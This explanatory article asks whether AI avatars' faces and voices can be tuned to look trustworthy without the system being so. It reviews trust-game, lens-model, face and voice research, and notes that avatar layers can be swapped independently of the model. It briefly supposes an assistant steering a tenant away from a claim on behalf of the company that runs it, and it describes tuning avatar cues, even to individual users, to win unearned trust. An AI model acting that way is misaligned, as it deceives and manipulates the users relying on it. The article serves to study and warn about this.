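# Can AI avatars be optimized to trigger trust cues that track nothing real?

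## What does it mean for a trust cue to track something real?

An AI avatar is the face, body or voice through which an AI system addresses a user. It usually speaks text written by a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text. The avatar's makers decide how old the face looks, how often it smiles and how low the voice sounds. Some now make these choices by preference tuning, which trains a model to produce the outputs that human or automatic judges prefer in comparisons. People decide within a fraction of a second whether a face or voice seems trustworthy, and with human strangers that first impression is a poor predictor of behavior. Avatars could therefore come to look and sound trustworthy whether or not the systems behind them are.

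A tenant asks an AI system whether her landlord may keep her deposit because of a scuffed wall. It replies in text that he may not, because scuffs count as ordinary wear, and that she should write to him within fourteen days. If the same model gave the same answer through an avatar of a woman with a warm voice and a slight smile, the advice would be no more likely to be correct. But the tenant may feel surer of it and post her letter without checking the deadline.

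### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. Whether the advice deserves the tenant's trust depends on the system, not on her attitude. On the encyclopedia's account, to trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to them while relying on them to be competent and willing to do a particular thing, so the tenant might trust the system about deposits but not about a rash.

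Many philosophers hold that trust is more than reliance, because only trust can be betrayed. A broken alarm clock can disappoint its owner but not betray them, and software may be more like the clock than like a friend. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from organizational psychology that doesn't mention betrayal. It defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of ...", in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the one who trusts.

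They also distinguish perceived trustworthiness, which is how trustworthy people rate a face, voice or system to be, from actual trustworthiness, which is how the person or system behaves when someone relies on it. An AI's actual trustworthiness depends mainly on how often it is right and whether it serves the user's interest. An assistant might be perfectly accurate about tenancy law and still steer a tenant away from a claim because a letting agency runs the assistant. Actual trustworthiness also depends on who is using the system. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer classifier that is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If a patient with light skin and a patient with dark skin both demand 90% accuracy, only the patient with light skin should trust it.

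A trust cue is a feature of a face, voice or manner that makes people more willing to trust the person or avatar that has it. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, use the related term "trustworthiness cue" more broadly, for any information within a system that can contribute to a user's judgment, including accuracy figures and documentation. They warn about cues that affect trust without reflecting anything about the underlying model, such as the surface look of a design. A feature counts as a trust cue only because of its effect on people, so whether it goes along with good conduct has to be measured separately.

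### The trust game

That measurement requires one number for trust and another for trustworthiness, and the trust game provides both. The economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the game in 1995. EconPort's *Investment Game*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, gives the usual rules. Two players start with $10 each. Player 1 may send any part of her $10 to Player 2, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. Player 2 sees the amount and then returns as much or as little as he likes, but the experimenter does not triple the money he returns.

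Suppose Player 1 sends $6 and keeps $4. The $6 becomes $18, so Player 2 now holds $28. He returns $9. Player 1 finishes with $13 and Player 2 with $19, both more than the $10 they started with. If Player 2 had returned nothing, he would have finished with $28 and Player 1 with $4.

A purely selfish Player 2 always returns nothing, and a Player 1 who foresees this sends nothing. In the original experiment, the players were anonymous and met only once. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* explains that this removed reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment as reasons to send money. Trust is then the natural explanation for money sent, although some players may just be generous. Economists can estimate this generosity separately with a control version in which Player 2 cannot return anything.

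The amount sent measures perceived trustworthiness, and the share of the tripled money returned (half, in the round above) measures actual trustworthiness. An experiment can easily collect the first measure without the second. In *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games*, Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues (2012) showed investors computer-generated faces and told them, falsely, that each one stood for a real player. The investments measured how trustworthy each face seemed, but no real players were returning money, so a design like this cannot show whether the investors were right.

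### Agreement and validity

Agreement is how similarly different people rate the same face or voice. Validity is how strongly a cue or judgment correlates with actual trustworthiness. The invented example below has perfect agreement and no validity. Three people rate four faces for trustworthiness from 1 to 7, and the people pictured then play the trust game as Player 2.

| Face | Upturn of the mouth | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Share returned |
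| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 mm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 45% |
| B | 3 mm | 5 | 5 | 5 | 30% |
| C | 1 mm | 3 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| D | 0 mm | 2 | 2 | 2 | 35% |

The raters agreed almost completely. They all ranked C third and B second, but C returned the most and B returned the least.

A correlation coefficient, written *r*, puts a number on this. It runs from −1 to +1 and describes how closely two columns of figures rise and fall together. To work it out, take each face's distance from the average in both columns. The ratings average 4, so the four faces stand at +2, +1, −1 and −2. The returns average 40%, so they stand at +5, −10, +10 and −5. Multiply each pair and the products are +10, −10, −10 and +10, which add up to zero. The full formula divides that sum by a measure of how spread out the two columns are, so that the units drop out:

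*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

Here *r* is 0, and knowing the rating doesn't help predict the return. If the four people had instead returned 30%, 35%, 45% and 50%, in that order, *r* would be −1. The raters would have ranked them exactly backwards while agreeing with one another just as much as before.

Most real correlations fall somewhere in between, and those values are hard to picture. One way to read them is to draw two people at random and ask how often the one with the higher rating also behaves better. If ratings and behavior both follow a bell curve, this happens 50% of the time when *r* is 0, about 56% when it is 0.2, 67% when it is 0.5 and 80% when it is 0.8.

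A common statistic can make raters seem to agree more than they do. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) point out in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* that most studies of faces report Cronbach's alpha, which describes how reliable the *average* rating is and rises as researchers add raters. If any two raters correlate at 0.3, alpha is about 0.81 with ten raters and 0.96 with fifty, even though individual raters agree no more than before. The average correlation between pairs of raters measures their agreement more directly. It reflects whether people order and space the faces alike, but is unaffected by how generous they are, so a rater who scores every face one point higher than the others still correlates perfectly with them.

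People can agree closely about a face and still be wrong. Agreement between independent witnesses is usually good evidence, but raters who have all learned the same associations are not independent. In psychologist David Kenny's (2021) model, all of the agreement between people judging a complete stranger comes from shared stereotypes, and knowledge of the person becomes the main source of agreement only with acquaintance. If everyone has learned to associate an upturned mouth with kindness, everyone will rate face A highly, whatever A does with the money.

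### The lens model

The lens model is the standard tool for keeping these relations apart. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces it to an analogy by the psychologist Fritz Heider, which his colleague Egon Brunswik developed to study visual perception. In the model, a person wants to know something she cannot observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather. She can see it only through cues she can observe, such as today's temperature, as if through a lens.

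Each cue then has two correlations. Its validity (Brunswik's term was "ecological validity") is its correlation with the hidden thing, and its utilization is its correlation with the person's judgment. In the table, the upturn of the mouth correlates perfectly with the ratings and not at all with the returns, so its utilization is 1 and its validity is 0. Now suppose small print under each photograph gave the share that the person pictured returned in an earlier game, and people tend to return similar shares from game to game. The small print would have high validity, but if none of the raters read it, its utilization would be zero. The two correlations can differ because validity depends on how the world is arranged, while utilization depends on the judge's habits.

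Researchers can also study one side alone. *Personality judgments from everyday images of faces* examined which facial cues people use, regardless of whether those cues are valid. Kenneth Hammond covered both sides in a 1955 study that Kaufmann and colleagues describe. He had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median psychologist's estimates correlated with the scores at 0.47. Because Hammond also had the correlations for each cue, he could examine whether the errors came from weak cues or from the way the psychologists used them.

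A formula from 1964, the lens model equation, makes that diagnosis exact. Leaving out a term that is often small, it reads:

accuracy ≈ *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ

*R*ₑ is how well the cues could predict the hidden thing if someone weighted them ideally. *R*ₛ is how consistently the judge applies her own weighting, and *G* is how closely that weighting resembles the ideal one. Since none of the three can exceed 1, accuracy cannot rise above *R*ₑ, however confident or practiced the judge is. If the cues in a face predict conduct at only 0.1, a judge with ideal weights and a consistency of 0.9 reaches 0.09.

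A cue's validity is also a property of a population rather than of a single face. A white coat is a good cue to medical training in a hospital but nearly worthless at a fancy-dress party. If a guest at the party faints, people may still turn to the man in the coat out of habit. A trust cue therefore tracks something real if it correlates with actual trustworthiness among the people or systems that the user is likely to meet.

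Schlicker and colleagues apply the lens model to AI. In addition to validity and utilization, they include two conditions: a cue must be available to the user, and the user must notice it. A system's accuracy on a relevant test may be an excellent cue, but it does little to help users who never open the link to it. A human-like appearance is easy to notice, but Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may be unrelated to actual trustworthiness, since a designer could give it to any system, capable or not.

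### The three layers of an avatar

This is easy to do because engineers typically build avatars in three layers, each a separate piece of software. A language model generates the words, a speech synthesizer turns them into a voice, and a video model draws a face whose lips and expressions match the sound. Users experience the layers together as a persona, the whole character made up of the avatar and the manner of the text.

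Companies that sell avatars advertise the separation as a convenience. In the documentation for Tavus' *Conversational Video Interface*, Face and Voice are "separate primitives", which a customer sets up apart from the character's knowledge and behavior. HeyGen's LiveAvatar service has a mode in which the customer supplies the language model and the voice, and the service only renders video to fit the audio. LiveKit's *Bringing AI avatars to voice agents* shows developers how to add a face to an existing voice agent in a few lines of code while keeping full control of the agent's logic. A customer can even connect the face to a server that returns predetermined replies, without a language model, according to Tavus' *Layers and Modes Overview*.

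The company could replace the smiling woman with a stern old man without changing the advice that the tenant with the scuffed wall gets about her deposit. It could also keep the woman but switch to a cheaper, less accurate model, and her face would look the same.

The voice is harder to separate from the words. Some newer systems use a single speech-to-speech model to produce both the words and the tone, so a developer cannot swap one without the other. The face is still separate in these systems. LiveAvatar, for example, lets customers connect a hosted speech-to-speech agent, such as OpenAI Realtime or Gemini Live, and adds the video.

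## How fast, how alike and how accurately do people judge trust from faces?

A developer can give a language model almost any face, so it matters what users read into faces. Most of the evidence comes from experiments where psychologists showed people photographs of strangers and asked how trustworthy the strangers looked. People need about a tenth of a second to decide. Their averaged ratings are very stable but barely predict how the strangers behave.

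### Speed

Willis and Todorov (2006), in *First impressions*, ran five experiments with unfamiliar faces, one each for attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness, competence and aggressiveness. Participants saw each face for 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds. Their judgments after 100 milliseconds already correlated highly with judgments that people had made without a time limit. A longer look mainly made participants more confident and didn't significantly raise the correlation for any trait.

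In 2009 Todorov, Pakrashi and Oosterhof tried even shorter exposures. According to South Palomares and Young (2017), in *Facial first impressions of partner preference traits*, trustworthiness ratings after 33 milliseconds corresponded somewhat with unhurried ratings, and the correspondence improved as exposure rose to 167 milliseconds.

South Palomares and Young showed 30 students everyday photographs of opposite-sex faces for 33, 100 or 500 milliseconds. Because the visual system can keep processing an image after it disappears, they immediately covered each face with a mask, a scrambled version of the same photograph with the same colors and brightness. They then compared the students' trustworthiness ratings with the average rating from 20 people who had looked for as long as they liked. Even at 33 milliseconds, the students' ratings matched that average better than chance. The match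 was modestly better at 100 milliseconds and did not improve further at 500.

All of these experiments measured how closely quick judgments matched slow ones. None tested whether the people in the photographs were trustworthy. The results therefore show that extra time changes people's judgments little, but the quick and slow judgments could be equally right or equally wrong.

### Which faces look trustworthy

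In *The functional basis of face evaluation*, Oosterhof and Todorov (2008) studied what people see in faces that show no emotion. They asked 55 people to describe such faces in their own words and sorted the more than 1,100 descriptions into traits. Another 327 people then rated the faces on these traits and on dominance. The ratings were strongly correlated, so a face that looked responsible usually looked attractive too and seldom looked aggressive.

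Principal components analysis reduces overlapping measures like these to a few dimensions that don't overlap. Here, one dimension accounted for 63.3% of the variation in the average ratings and another for 18.3%. Oosterhof and Todorov interpreted the first as valence, or how good or bad the person seems overall, and the second as dominance. When they left trustworthiness out of the analysis, trustworthiness ratings still correlated with the valence dimension at 0.92.

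So people who rate a stranger's face for trustworthiness may be reporting little more than a general good or bad impression, though this depends on how the question is worded. Sutherland and Young (2022), in *Understanding trait impressions from faces*, cite a 2021 study in which Lin and colleagues told raters that a trustworthy person is someone they can rely on to be honest and truthful. With that definition, trustworthiness was no longer closely related to warmth, the main dimension. Many studies leave the word undefined, so their participants may take it to mean friendly or approachable.

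Oosterhof and Todorov also built a model that can make a face look more or less trustworthy. From laser scans of real faces they derived 50 numbers that together describe a face's shape. They generated 300 random faces, had 29 people rate them for trustworthiness, and used the ratings to find the direction in this 50-dimensional space along which perceived trustworthiness changes most. Altering a face is then a matter of addition:

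new face = *x* + *s* × *v*

Here *x* is the original face's 50 numbers, *v* is the direction, and *s* is how far the face is moved in that direction, in standard deviations. When 17 new people rated faces altered with the model, their ratings of trustworthiness rose with *s*. The ratings rose more steeply at the untrustworthy end of the scale, so people are better at telling apart two untrustworthy-looking faces than two trustworthy-looking ones.

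Large values of *s* exaggerate the relevant features, as a caricature does. At −8 standard deviations people classified the faces as angry, and at +4 and +8 as happy. Oosterhof and Todorov had not put emotion into the model, since they built it from neutral faces that raters had judged only for trustworthiness. They explain the result as overgeneralization. An angry or happy expression helps predict what someone is about to do, and people read faces at rest the same way. Someone whose mouth naturally turns up at the corners is therefore trusted somewhat more, as if they were smiling.

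Feminine faces also look more trustworthy, although in Oosterhof and Todorov's model femininity had more to do with dominance. Sutherland and Young add healthy skin tone, head tilt and older age, and stress that these cues work in combination. For example, a smile can look confident or appeasing depending on head tilt and the person's gender. Vernon and colleagues (2014) used 65 facial measurements from everyday photographs to predict more than half of the variation in people's impressions of new photographs.

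People also tend to judge typical faces as trustworthy. In 2015 Sofer and colleagues showed people a series of faces that ran from less to more attractive, with a typical face in between. Perceived attractiveness kept rising along the series, but perceived trustworthiness peaked near the typical face. A designer who made a face as attractive as possible would therefore go past the point where it looks most trustworthy.

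Most of these raters lived in Western countries. Jones, DeBruine and many collaborators therefore repeated Oosterhof and Todorov's rating study with more than 11,000 participants in 11 world regions, and published the results in 2021. Valence and dominance emerged across the regions under the original method of analysis, but the regions looked much less alike under another method that allows the dimensions to correlate. The broad good-or-bad impression seems to be similar across regions, but the finer structure depends on where the raters live and on the method of analysis.

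### How far raters agree

The 63.3% above is for *average* ratings, and averaging hides most of the disagreement between individuals. *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces* (Rule, Krendl and colleagues, 2013) also reports how well pairs of raters agreed. When 50 students rated photographs of 46 other students, the average correlation between two raters was 0.20. It was 0.10 for photographs of business executives and 0.19 for soldiers. People agree more than chance would predict, but two people rating the same photographs would still disagree a lot.

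Yet for the same 46 faces, Cronbach's alpha, the reliability of the average rating, was 0.92. Both numbers can be true because averaging largely cancels out individual differences between raters. Each rating can be treated as the sum of a shared part, which everyone sees in the face, and a private part, which is the rater's own taste plus noise. If any two raters correlate at 0.25, the shared part makes up 0.25 of the variance in one person's ratings and the private part 0.75. Averaging 50 raters leaves the shared variance at 0.25 but shrinks the private variance to 0.75 / 50 = 0.015. The shared part is then 0.25 / 0.265, or 94%, of the variance in the average rating.

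The Spearman-Brown formula does this in one step, for *k* raters who correlate with one another at *r*:

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = (50 × 0.25) / (1 + 49 × 0.25) = 12.5 / 13.25 ≈ 0.94

If another 50 people rated the same faces, their average ratings should correlate with the first panel's at about 0.94. A single new rater's scores would correlate with the first panel's average at only about 0.49, so she would put two randomly chosen faces in the panel's order about two times in three.

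In *Can I Trust This Person?*, Pandeirada, Fernandes and colleagues (2022) collected trustworthiness ratings of 231 neutral faces from 737 Portuguese adults online and 119 people in a laboratory. They measured agreement between average ratings with the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 when two sets of ratings match. It was 0.92 between young adults online and the laboratory group. The online averages agreed with those from a Dutch study at 0.95 for the faces both studies used, and with those from a Spanish study, which had shown its faces in grayscale, at 0.78. The online raters gave women's faces an average of 4.07 out of 7 and men's faces 3.71.

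Anyone who wants a face that a large audience will trust therefore has a stable target, but many individuals will not find that face especially trustworthy. In 2017 Hehman, Sutherland, Flake and Slepian analyzed about 700,000 ratings of faces to find out why they vary. Some of the variation came from faces that everyone rated higher, and some came from raters who were more generous to every face. A substantial share came from particular people responding to particular faces. Ann might find one man more trustworthy than other people do, even though she is no more trusting than they are in general. *Face evaluation*, a later paper from Todorov's group, concludes that researchers need models of individual raters and describes a way to build them. With such a model, a designer could fit a face to one user's taste instead of the average.

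The rating also depends on the photograph. Todorov and Porter showed in 2014 that different pictures of one person can vary in perceived trustworthiness and other traits as much as pictures of different people do, or more. Rule and colleagues collected two photographs each of 38 minor celebrities who had been arrested, one a mug shot and one from the media. The mug shots averaged 3.13 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the media photographs 4.02. The other pictures in the set also affected ratings. Winners of the Nobel Peace Prize scored 4.23 when they appeared among the mug shots but 3.96 among the media photographs. A person's character doesn't change between two photographs, so at least this part of the impression can't reflect it.

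### Accuracy

Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, pooled the existing studies in two meta-analyses. Across faces, perceived and actual trustworthiness correlated at 0.14. For two people drawn at random, and assuming that both measures follow a bell curve, the chance that the one who looks more trustworthy also behaves better is:

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π = 0.5 + 0.1405 / 3.1416 ≈ 54.5%

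A coin would be right 50% of the time, so the faces are worth four or five extra correct choices in a hundred.

Even that probably overstates how accurate any single judge is. These studies usually compare people's conduct with a rating averaged over many raters, which removes noise that remains in one person's ratings. Suppose that raters correlate at 0.25, as in the example above, and that only the shared part of their ratings carries any information about conduct. One person's ratings would then correlate with conduct at about 0.07, and that person would choose correctly about 52% of the time.

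Foo and colleagues' other meta-analysis looked at perceivers instead of faces and found a larger effect (*r* = 0.27), but that effect measures something different, namely whether perceivers as a group do better than chance. If nearly everyone does slightly better than chance, the effect can be sizable even though no one is very accurate. The effect they found was stronger for aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than for honesty, criminality or the return of money. Foo and colleagues conclude that the accuracy they found is "unlikely to be of practical utility".

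Findings conflict on whether people can judge trustworthiness from faces with any accuracy. Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) review both sides in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?* In one experiment with a positive result, Bonnefon, Hopfensitz and De Neys (2013) showed people photographs of trust game players who had either repaid trust or betrayed it. Participants sent money more often to those who had repaid it. Accuracy in this and similar studies was around 55%.

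However, the conditions under which people beat chance differ between studies. Bonnefon and colleagues found above-chance accuracy only when they cropped out hair and clothing, and accuracy was higher for women's faces. Tognetti and colleagues, also in 2013, found it with uncropped photographs, and for men's faces but not women's. Several later experiments with positive results reused Bonnefon and colleagues' photographs, and some deliberately selected the ones that earlier participants had judged most accurately, so these experiments aren't fresh evidence that people can judge strangers in general.

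Rule and colleagues found no evidence in three settings that people can judge trustworthiness accurately from faces. Fifteen executives later convicted of fraud received an average trustworthiness rating of 3.85, against 3.97 for executives of the same rank in the same industries. Twenty-five American soldiers convicted of war crimes averaged 4.01, and 25 who had received the Purple Heart averaged 4.12. Neither difference was statistically significant. The executives' photographs all predated their arrests, and none of the soldiers' photographs were mug shots. Rule and colleagues suspect that mug shots explain some of the earlier positive results, such as those of a 2008 study that compared wanted criminals with winners of prizes like the Nobel.

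In the third setting, researchers tempted 46 students to cheat. Each student sat alone with a kitchen timer and had five minutes to answer as many test questions as possible for a chance at $100. An experimenter watched through a one-way mirror behind the blinds and saw 26 of them cheat by working after the bell rang. Students at another university then rated photographs of them, and the correlation between perceived trustworthiness and cheating was only 0.06. The photographs did carry some other information about the students. Ratings of extraversion from the same faces correlated with how extraverted the students said they were, and ratings of intelligence correlated with their test scores.

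These null results are weaker evidence than they seem. Fifty raters is plenty, but the number of people photographed limits what such a study can detect. With 46 faces, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be statistically significant, so the study would usually miss a true correlation of 0.14. Rule and colleagues' results exclude a strong link between looks and honesty, but they are compatible with the small one that Foo and colleagues found.

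### A trust game with altered faces

Jaeger and colleagues used one experiment to measure both how strongly faces sway people's trust and how accurately people judge trustworthiness from them. They first had 31 people play the trust game as Player 2, who decides how much money to return. Both players had 12 Swiss francs. Player 1 could send 10 francs or nothing, and the experimenters tripled the 10 to 30. In each of five rounds with anonymous partners, Player 2 decided in advance how much of the 30 francs to return. The average return was 6.78 francs, so sending the 10 francs lost money on average. Nine of the 31 never returned anything.

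Then 131 other people took the role of Player 1. They played one round with each of the 31, whom they saw only in a photograph with a neutral expression and the hair cropped out. At the end, the experimenters paid both players real money for one round picked at random. Fifty-six participants saw the original photographs. The other 75 saw versions that software had shifted 30% of the way toward a trustworthy-looking or an untrustworthy-looking face from Oosterhof and Todorov's model. The change was subtle, but the untrustworthy versions averaged 2.32 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.89 for the originals and 3.25 for the trustworthy versions.

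Showing the trustworthy version of a person's photograph instead of the untrustworthy one multiplied the odds that a participant would send money by 2.70, even though the person and what that person would do with the money were the same. For example, a participant with a 40% chance of sending money to the untrustworthy version would have a 64% chance of sending it to the trustworthy one.

Actual trustworthiness had no detectable effect. Among participants who saw the original photographs, an increase of one standard deviation in the amount someone returned multiplied the odds of sending money by 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.23), which would raise a 50% chance to 51%. The two odds ratios are not directly comparable because they describe different kinds of change. But even at the top of the interval, an increase of two standard deviations in actual trustworthiness would multiply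 the odds by only about 1.5.

The participants' earnings support the same conclusion. Over the 31 rounds, they earned 257.1 francs on average. Sending money at random would have earned 260.1 francs, always sending it 210, and never sending it 310. Participants sent money in 54% of the rounds. Someone who sent it just as often without seeing the faces could have expected about 256 francs, so seeing them added roughly one franc.

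People may send money for reasons other than trust, for instance because refusing feels rude, so in a further study Jaeger and colleagues paid 266 people according to how accurately they predicted what each player would return. Their predictions were not detectably related to the real returns, whether the photographs were cropped or included the hair. The player's gender made no difference, and more confident predictions were no more accurate.

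One result did suggest some accuracy. Participants rated the faces after the trust game, and in the group that saw the original photographs, those ratings had a small but statistically significant relationship with actual returns (coefficient 0.078, *p* = 0.004). Jaeger and colleagues discount this result because a Bayesian analysis of the same data favored no relationship. In the prediction study, the coefficient for the cropped photographs was nearly as large, at 0.066, but far too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The relationship in the trust game could be noise, or it could reflect the faint accuracy that Foo and colleagues found across the literature.

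The experiment was too small to settle which. Jaeger and colleagues report that their data were 34.5 times more likely if actual trustworthiness had no effect on who got money than if it had one, but that calculation draws on 1,736 decisions about only 31 people. With 31 faces, a correlation would need to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The participants were mostly young, came from a single university's pool and saw still photographs. Some studies suggest that people do better after a brief conversation, though others have found no advantage. The small number of faces doesn't weaken the result for the altered faces in the same way, because each of the 31 people appeared in both versions.

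### Living up to one's looks

If faces do predict conduct a little, it may be because people come to behave as their faces lead others to expect, as Slepian and Ames (2016) suggest in *Internalized Impressions*. In their account, strangers smile at a trustworthy-looking child and confide in a trustworthy-looking adult, and the person comes to expect trust and tries to deserve it.

They tested this on 90 business students. Two days before the experiment, they photographed the students with neutral expressions, and 30 people online rated the photographs. In the experiment, each student privately drew a card marked "high" or "low" and decided whether to tell a partner the truth about it. The two then spent two or three minutes trying to convince each other that they were honest, and each decided whether to believe the other. Students who were believed earned 10 points if they had told the truth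 and 20 if they had lied, and a partner who believed a lie lost 20. Each student played with ten partners, and students told the truth in 62% of the 900 resulting choices.

Students with more trustworthy-looking faces told the truth more often, with a correlation of 0.22. By the formula above, someone who chose the more trustworthy-looking of two students would pick the more honest one about 57% of the time. Before the game, the students had predicted how often their partners would believe them and how often they themselves would tell the truth. Those who looked more trustworthy expected to be believed more often (a correlation of 0.26), those who expected to be believed more often intended to be more honest (0.38), and those who intended to be more honest mostly were (0.72).

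This fits the idea, but the evidence is thin. The link between looks and honesty only just reached significance (*p* = 0.041), and it comes from a single class. The study was correlational, so some other cause could explain both the students' expectations and their conduct. Some of the students also knew one another, although the result held when Slepian and Ames accounted for familiarity. If they are right, the little validity that faces have comes from years of other people's reactions, so a copy of someone's face would not be a valid cue to anyone else's honesty.

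### Faces next to a track record

In most of these experiments participants had only the face to go on, which makes their reliance on it more excusable. They might ignore it if they had better information. Rezlescu and colleagues tested this with pairs of computer-generated faces from Oosterhof and Todorov's model. Each pair showed an untrustworthy-looking and a trustworthy-looking version of the same character.

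When they saw only the face, 15 participants invested an average of 43.69 out of 100 virtual pounds in the untrustworthy versions and 61.91 in the trustworthy ones, or 42% more. The stakes were low, with each virtual pound worth a tenth of a penny. But the gap was almost the same when Rezlescu and colleagues gave 20 other people £5 to invest in each round and paid out one round at random. This group invested £2.00 in the untrustworthy versions and £2.80 in the trustworthy ones, or 40% more.

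In a separate experiment, Rezlescu and colleagues showed 52 people each partner's face next to the partner's record in earlier games. The records were easy to read and plainly good or bad. Participants invested an average of 67.39 virtual pounds in partners with a good record and 20.65 in those with a bad one, so they clearly understood the records. The face still made a difference of 6%, with 45.2 virtual pounds going to trustworthy-looking partners and 42.4 to untrustworthy-looking ones. The researchers found no sign that the face mattered more or less when the record was good than when it was bad.

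So a clear record of conduct can almost, but not entirely, remove the face's influence on the decision. In this experiment the record moved investments about 17 times as much as the face did. But participants could see the record on screen as they chose, and outside a laboratory people often have to remember what someone did. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes an experiment that worked like a game of telephone. Participants learned how much various characters had shared with others, then judged how far they trusted each one. Those judgments were taught to the next group, whose own judgments were passed on in turn. After several rounds, the judgments had drifted back toward favoring pleasant-looking faces. Later groups trusted a happy, attractive character to share even when the first group had learned that the character shared less than they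 expected.

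## What makes a voice sound trustworthy, and does it predict conduct?

Some AI assistants have no face, so users can judge them only by their voice and words. Psychologists study voices much as they study faces. They record strangers, ask other people how trustworthy the strangers sound, and occasionally measure how the strangers behave. Listeners seem to agree about voices at least as much as viewers agree about faces. Researchers have found it harder to identify which sounds make a voice seem trustworthy. In the most direct test, men whom listeners would trust with money did not return more of it than other men did.

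### How quickly and how closely listeners agree

McAleer, Todorov and Belin (2014), in *How Do You Say ‘Hello’?*, recorded 64 Scottish speakers, half of them men, reading a telephone conversation in a neutral tone. They extracted each speaker's "hello", which lasted about 390 milliseconds, and played it online to 320 listeners. Each listener rated the voices from 1 to 9 on one of ten traits, such as trustworthiness, warmth or dominance.

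With 28 listeners, Cronbach's alpha for trustworthiness was 0.93. Run backwards, the Spearman-Brown formula gives an estimate of how well two individual listeners agreed:

*r* = alpha / (*k* − (*k* − 1) × alpha) = 0.93 / (28 − 27 × 0.93) ≈ 0.32

That is more than the 0.10 to 0.20 that Rule and colleagues found for faces, although the methods differed. McAleer and colleagues played each voice twice and excluded ten people whose ratings were erratic or nearly all the same, which would tend to raise agreement.

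The traits overlapped much as they do for faces. For men's voices, a general good-or-bad dimension accounted for 56% of the variation in average ratings, and dominance accounted for another 32%. The pattern for women's voices was similar. Men who sounded trustworthy also sounded likeable, with a correlation of 0.93, even though different people rated the two traits.

Lavan (2023), in *The Time Course of Person Perception From Voices*, examined how short a sound can be and still give an impression of the speaker. Lavan cut recordings of 100 young adults holding the vowel "ah" to lengths between 25 and 800 milliseconds. Each of the 618 listeners heard only one length, and Lavan measured how closely their ratings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement on dominance was above 0.81 even at 25 milliseconds. Agreement on trustworthiness was 0.64 at 25 milliseconds and rose, with some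 fluctuations, to 0.78 at 800.

Listeners agree quickly on how dominant a voice sounds, partly because they can tell a man's voice from a woman's almost at once and tend to rate men's voices as more dominant. When Lavan analyzed men's and women's voices separately, agreement on dominance built up gradually for women's voices, as it did for trustworthiness, but was still fast for men's.

Like alpha, Lavan's figures describe the average ratings of a group, here 22 to 36 listeners. By the formula above, agreement between individual listeners about trustworthiness was only about 0.1, even after 800 milliseconds. This measure is stricter than a correlation because it counts two listeners as disagreeing if one gives higher ratings overall. A held vowel also has no accent and almost no melody, so listeners have much less to agree about than with a spoken "hello".

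### Which sounds matter

When someone speaks, air from the lungs makes the vocal folds vibrate. Listeners hear the rate of vibration, called the fundamental frequency or F0, as pitch. Men typically speak at 100 to 120 hertz (vibrations per second) and women at 200 to 240. The intonation contour is how pitch changes over a word or sentence, such as the rise at the end of many questions. Speech rate in English is usually four to six syllables per second.

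Voice quality is how clear, rough or breathy a voice sounds. One measure is the harmonics-to-noise ratio, which compares the regular part of the sound with the noise in it. The ratio is low when a voice is hoarse. Jitter and shimmer are tiny irregularities in pitch and loudness, respectively, from one vibration to the next.

Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann (2025), in *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?*, reviewed 24 studies, 14 of them on human voices. The table counts the results for human voices.

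| Feature | Studies that tested it | What sounded more trustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pitch | 11 | Lower in four, higher in two, dependent on context in one, no significant effect in four |
| Intonation | 4 | More pitch movement or a particular contour in three, no significant effect in one |
| Speech rate | 3 | Faster in two, no significant effect in one |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | 4 | Lower in two, higher in one, no significant effect in one |
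| Jitter and shimmer | 4 | More of both in one, no significant effect in three |
| Length of recording | 2 | Longer in both |

Pitch has attracted the most research, but the results conflict, probably in part because the methods differ. In *Voice-based assessments of trustworthiness, competence, and warmth in blind and sighted adults*, Oleszkiewicz, Pisanski and colleagues (2017) used software to raise or lower the pitch of recordings. Both blind and sighted listeners rated men's voices as more trustworthy when the pitch was lowered. McAleer and colleagues compared different men at their natural pitch, and those with higher voices made a better impression. Men who differ in pitch also differ in other ways, such as how rough their voices are, so the two designs don't measure quite the same thing.

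The audience also matters. Baus, McAleer and colleagues (2019), in *Forming social impressions from voices in native and foreign languages*, played the Scottish hellos to Spanish listeners. Schild, Stern and Zettler (2020), in *Linking men's voice pitch to actual and perceived trustworthiness across domains*, later obtained both sets of ratings and compared them. For the same recordings, men's pitch correlated with perceived trustworthiness at 0.51 among the original Glasgow listeners and 0.08 among the Spanish listeners. With only about 30 male voices, both figures are imprecise, but a designer could not safely assume that a pitch that sounds trustworthy to listeners in Glasgow will also sound trustworthy to listeners in Barcelona.

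The speaker's words can even reverse the effect of pitch. In a study by O'Connor and Barclay, men with lower-pitched voices sounded more trustworthy when their words were friendly, while men with higher-pitched voices sounded more trustworthy when the words were antisocial. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues conclude that studies of pitch alone are inconclusive, and that results make more sense when researchers consider several vocal features together and the situation.

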